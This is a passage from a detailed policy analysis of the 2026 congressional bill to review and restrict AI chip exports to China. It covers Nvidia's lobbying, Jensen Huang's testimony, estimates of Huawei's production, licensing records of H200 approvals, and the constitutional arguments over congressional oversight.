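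Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms sales procedure, and no court has struck it down. None of the resolutions has stopped a sale, which suggests that the review itself would take little formal power from the president. The ban on restricted chips would constrain the president much more. Congress can lawfully impose it, but opponents can still argue that limiting a president's options during negotiations would be unwise.

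Other critics objected to using the defence bill for this purpose. In November 2026, after the Huang scandal had made new chip controls more likely, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) for a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

### How far the White House committed itself

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" when he commented in January 2026, and he appears to be the only White House official who publicly opposed the bill itself. The White House usually sets out formal objections in a Statement of Administration Policy when a bill nears a floor vote. It appears to have issued none on H.R. 6875, which never came to the House floor as a separate bill.

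Other officials spoke about chip policy more generally. Bessent said in November that the existing restrictions were the proper ones, which implied that Congress didn't need to add to them. After the hearing on 3 December, a White House spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American innovators. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote him defending the administration's record, not opposing the bill. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. The administration was therefore less united on export controls than Sacks's comment might suggest, although Rubio was talking about equipment, not H200s.

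### The January posts

The most public attack on the bill came from outside the government. About a dozen conservative influencers criticised it before the January committee vote, all within two days. They included the activist Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who managed part of Trump's 2020 campaign. According to Khawam, the posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typo, a lowercase L for the capital I in "AI". People writing independently would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the two writers probably copied from a common source.

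Several of the posts described the Republican-led bill as a Democratic project. Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and argued that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could "greenlight" chip sales to China. That misdescribes the bill, which would let Congress block a licence that BIS proposed to grant but not approve one itself. Her complaint that the bill takes control from Trump is more accurate, since it would at least delay sales he wanted to allow.

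Model Republic, a publication that documented the campaign, found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously organised paid political campaigns without disclosing the payments. The publication did not establish that anyone paid for the January posts. It noted that Huang opposed the bill and that Nvidia stood to lose billions, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

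Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions" to fight for sales to Chinese military companies, and offered to debate him "anytime, anywhere." He dismissed Loomer's argument as Nvidia's lobbying talking points. Nvidia had an obvious motive to pay for the posts, and its arguments overlapped with some of them, but neither fact shows that it did.

### Nvidia's lobbying and Huang's position now

Nvidia's direct lobbying is much better documented. In 2025 the company publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, which Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation made him "very suspicious" (*Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*). Huang also argued against the measure in a meeting with Trump, which TechRadar reported in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* the same week lawmakers dropped the proposal from the defence bill.

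Mills reports, citing Politico, that by late September 2026 Nvidia and AMD had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. They still argued that broad restrictions would close a large market to American companies and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

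Huang was less willing to make his case in public. Earlier in the year he declined Warren's invitation to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. When he later dined privately with Republican senators, Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the chip bills, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*.

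The scandal led Nvidia to announce, during the 11 days when Huang was out of his post, that it was "no longer shipping" H200s and some other chips to China, despite having government approval. After his return, Huang told House members on 1 December that he still believed America was stronger when its companies competed within limits set for national security.

At the Senate hearing two days later, members of both parties attacked that position. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he supported selling chips to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He replied that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt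 called this "totally unacceptable".

Banks also questioned Huang and accused him of dismissing warnings about national security. In a PBS News interview that evening, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), Banks said Huang had known chips were reaching China. Huang admits that smuggling happens, but testified that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

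In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics." He announced new compliance posts and a board committee on national security, and promised to share information about smuggling with the government. He also wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. This is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which he had fought. He evidently accepts priority for American buyers more readily than a law to enforce it.

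Huang now supports some export limits, priority for America, and continued sales of older chips to China where the government allows them. In his written testimony, he neither endorsed nor opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and said Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose. He did not say whether the company would resume H200 shipments.

He also did not say how old a chip must be before China may buy it. Nvidia already sells the more powerful Vera Rubin, so by his standard a Blackwell could soon count as older technology. The April Senate text would still ban its sale to China, because the text's limits are based on chip performance and would not rise when Nvidia released a better chip.

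## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Much of the argument over the bill concerns chips that China never received, because Nvidia delivered few H200s before it stopped shipping them. Neither side can therefore point to the full effects of the policy that the bill would restrain. The available evidence is mainly Beijing's behaviour, estimates of chip production, licensing records and the history of arms sales.

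### Do sales keep China dependent on American chips?

Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. By December 2025 they had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures repeated in *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions*.

Their government was less keen, and did more than tell them to pause their orders. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, write in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary", and reportedly discussed exemptions for universities and research. Because Beijing never published a ban, it could tighten or relax the restriction as it liked.

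This gives some support to Sacks's view. Beijing probably withholds American chips that Chinese companies want because it fears the chips will take customers from Huawei, as Sacks expects. But Beijing can prevent that by requiring buyers to take Chinese chips as well, as it reportedly did when it approved some purchases. Huawei then keeps its customers no matter how many H200s arrive. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", a remark that Khawam quotes.

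Chris McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Khawam suspects Beijing also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, at least when it turned down the H20. Under either explanation, China intends to build its own chips whether or not America sells it better ones.

Sacks also argues that a ban would strengthen Huawei by sending it more customers. That depends on whether Huawei could serve them. Egan and Sanders estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two forecasts converted into H200s by processing performance. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, assuming it uses all the high-bandwidth memory available to it. Bloomberg expects 600,000, plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. Egan and Sanders's conversion implies that a 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing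 performance. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the British research institute BISI, puts Huawei's best chips at 60–70% of the H200's capability.

Huawei could not have filled those orders for 2 million H200s on either forecast. If memory limits its production, a ban would lengthen Huawei's waiting list before increasing its output. Higher prices and guaranteed customers could still pay for better chips over several years, so Huang's warning may prove right in the long run. The Bernstein forecast that Huawei will take half the Chinese market is weak evidence for that warning, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia left, even if Huawei made no more chips.

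H200 sales to Chinese customers were a small part of Nvidia's revenue. *英伟达业绩大幅超预期 中国数据中心销售仍是主要不确定因素* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports that China accounted for $7.9 billion, or 8.2%, of Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said H200s for Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) gives as $89 billion. That is less than $890 million, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each.

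Nvidia's total revenue rose by a fifth in the next quarter, to $115.8 billion, so the company can evidently prosper without selling H200s to China. Revenue is a poor guide to whether China can do without Nvidia, because the dependence that Sacks describes comes from software. A better test would compare Chinese developers who received H200s with those who did not, to see which of them moved their programs to Huawei's chips.

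### How much computing power is at stake?

Egan and Sanders estimate that the January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips. They started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the older H100, by the end of 2025. Since the H200 only reached data centres in 2024, they put its share at 2 million. They then assumed that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to users in the United States. The rule lets China buy half as many as American users have bought, which gives 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the processing power of about 40,000 more H200s.

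The calculation is reasonable but rough. Egan and Sanders inferred the split between H100s and H200s from release dates, and the 85% comes from data on where AI supercomputers were in early 2025, not from sales records. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gets about 1 million H200s because it treats all 2 million as American sales. It adds that the rule might allow another million H100s. Saif Khan, a former Biden White House official, also put the total at about 2 million chips. Egan and Sanders get a similar result, 2.3 million H200-equivalents, when they include every model the rule could cover. They prefer the lower figure because they expect the administration to license only the two models on which it collects its 25%.

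The estimates also differ on how much the limit will grow. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, projects that it will rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. Egan and Sanders expect little increase, because most American customers have already switched to newer chips.

The 890,000 equals a little over two years of Chinese production, based on the CNAS forecast of 390,000 a year. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, gives a range of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year, according to IAPS. By that estimate, American sales could equal one and a half to four years of Chinese production. McGuire calculates that a million H200s would raise the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250%, which implies domestic output of 400,000, almost the same as the CNAS figure. All of these forecasts could be too low if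 China solves its memory shortage.

The comparison with annual output can also mislead because the cap applies to cumulative sales. China's factories would keep producing chips each year, but China would not get a new import allowance. American computing power has roughly tripled each year, and Egan and Sanders accept that if this continued and exports stayed fixed, the American lead would still widen. They oppose the sales anyway because 890,000 H200s would provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

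Sales to China might also reduce American supply. TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as the Blackwell, and its chief executive has said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia already had 700,000 H200s in stock, but TSMC would have had to make the rest of the 2 million that Chinese companies ordered.

On 19 November 2026, Mast released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026. That is about a quarter of the total requested, though some of the other requests may have been pending or withdrawn, not refused.

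The table lists the largest approvals that EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) found in the records, along with two smaller ones. It counts subsidiaries with their parent companies. The last column shows which buyers the committee said were on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | On the Pentagon's list |
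|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Yes |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | Not named |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | Not named |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | Yes |

The total of 879,868 is very close to the CNAS estimate of the cap, but this looks like a coincidence. The rule caps each model separately, and the AMD approvals in the table alone total 300,000 chips, far more than the roughly 40,000 H200-equivalents that Egan and Sanders allowed for AMD. American customers may have bought many more MI325Xs than Epoch AI had counted, or the approvals may include other AMD models. BIS may also have approved more chips than it would let AMD ship, since the cap limits shipments rather than approvals.

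Approval has also not led quickly to delivery. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to the Reuters report *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). In late August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia had started deliveries but forecast no data-centre revenue from China. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by then, according to people who spoke to the press.

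Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that on 17 November Kress announced the end of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Deliveries by then probably totaled tens of thousands of chips, a small fraction of the number approved. Shipment records from Nvidia and AMD would give the exact number, but the effect on the American lead would still be uncertain because, as *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* points out, there are no clear data on how much AI computing power China already has.

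### Can licence conditions keep the chips from China's military?

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the licences. He described the chips as "shipped", although the records show only approvals.

The Pentagon's list does not itself prohibit exports, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. Tencent, however, was already on the list when the January rule came out, so the timing cannot excuse the Tencent approvals.

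The Commerce Department answers, much as Lutnick did in February, that the rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Some are easy to check. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm that they match the licence application, though it can't determine who will use them in China.

BIS relies largely on the exporter's certifications about its buyer, which Egan and Sanders argue are almost impossible to verify. The buyer may be a front, or may pass the chips to another company once they are in China. They cite Sophgo, which Huawei probably used to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend processors. Location tracking would help detect chips that move, but not a military unit that rents time on them over the internet. Detecting that would depend on a cloud company such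 as Alibaba reporting the customer to its American supplier, even if the Communist Party told it not to.

McGuire adds that even if a certification were false, the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that the exporter knew. He thinks the rule would stop most or all exports if officials applied it faithfully, but would address none of the security concerns if they applied it loosely. The approvals suggest that BIS did not apply it as strictly as he had in mind.

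There is good evidence that China's military buys AI from civilian companies. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* cites dozens of military tenders for tools that run on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The military wants AI for uses including command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes.

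These contracts do not show that the military used a licensed H200. Egan and Sanders wrote in January, before Nvidia had delivered any, and few arrived later. But the DeepSeek tenders point to a weakness that inspecting data centres would not fix. A civilian company could keep every chip in its own building and train a model there that the army then uses. The rule requires certification that buyers will not transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download.

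Smuggling is a separate problem because smugglers do not apply for licences. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia and Huang denied that smuggling was happening until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025. In *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Nash (2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce departments are investigating whether buyers illegally rerouted Nvidia chips to China, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Mast's committee also says that Nvidia's licence requests named "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, but Mast is the bill's main sponsor and no court has ruled on the accusation.

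Supporters of the bill can reasonably argue that buyers who use front companies will also sign false certifications. Opponents could answer that smuggling weakens the case for a ban too, since smugglers supply chips whether or not BIS licenses their export. But smuggled chips are probably scarcer and more expensive than legal ones, so a ban that some buyers evade could still keep China short of computing power.

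To check whether the conditions work, American inspectors would have to trace delivered H200s and see who had used them, which they have no legal authority to do in China without Beijing's consent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise concludes that the licence terms are difficult to audit once the chips are in China. Until that changes, a lack of reported violations will be weak evidence that buyers are keeping their promises.

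### Should Congress decide, and would its review work?

Khawam answers the constitutional objection by arguing that presidents control exports under powers Congress delegated, and history supports this. Since 1949 Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each limited what officials could do.

Congress has also banned some exports outright. The arms sales law forbids munitions sales to state sponsors of terrorism, although the president can waive that ban for essential national security reasons. The chip bill has no waiver, and Khawam argues that it needs none because no plausible emergency would require America to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

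The joint resolution is also legally sound. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without sending the measure to the president, and a joint resolution does go to the president. The president can then veto it, which largely explains why every resolution against an arms sale has failed.

That record understates the review's effect. It leaves out sales that officials changed or dropped during the confidential consultations before formal notice, when committee staff get classified briefings and examine the buyer. Khawam writes that officials cooperate because they want to avoid a public fight that could offend the buyer's government. They also know that Congress might otherwise write a stricter law.

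Early consultation with committees on arms sales depends on goodwill. In February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold, and members' only remedy was a joint resolution. Khawam doubts that the same custom would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that disagrees with its purpose. Without early consultation, Congress would have 30 days to judge a complicated sale and might have to either let it through unexamined or block it on incomplete information.

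Events since Khawam wrote in March 2026 support that doubt. That month, Banks and Warren urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China and conduct a full security review. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In an arms sale, an objection from someone in that position would normally hold up the notice. The approvals Mast released continued through May.

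The bill's notice requirement would still give Congress information sooner. The public saw the BIS tables six months after they were dated, and only because Mast chose to release them. With advance notice, members could object before a sale went through, and an administration that expected a hostile hearing might propose a smaller sale or choose a different buyer.

Khawam also worries that a fixed ban may outlast the reasons for it. Legislators write a ban for the threats and technology of the moment, and repealing it takes a new law, which Congress may never pass. Khawam sees a strong case for putting the most powerful chips through notice and review too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. An administration could then quietly withdraw a sale that Congress disliked. He concedes that this would require an executive branch that regards congressional oversight as legitimate, and that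 the bill's drafters probably felt they could not count on one.

The version that negotiators reportedly put in the defence bill partly answers this concern. If the ban can expire after 18 months, it may end unless its supporters pass another law to keep it. The risk would instead be that it lapses while the reasons for it still hold.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, objects that the chip bills could complicate export control policy and make American companies less competitive. If the defence bill becomes law, the first proposed H200 sale will test that complaint and Khawam's doubts by showing how much delay the notice adds, whether BIS consults the committees before the 30 days begin, and whether it changes or withdraws a licence if they object.
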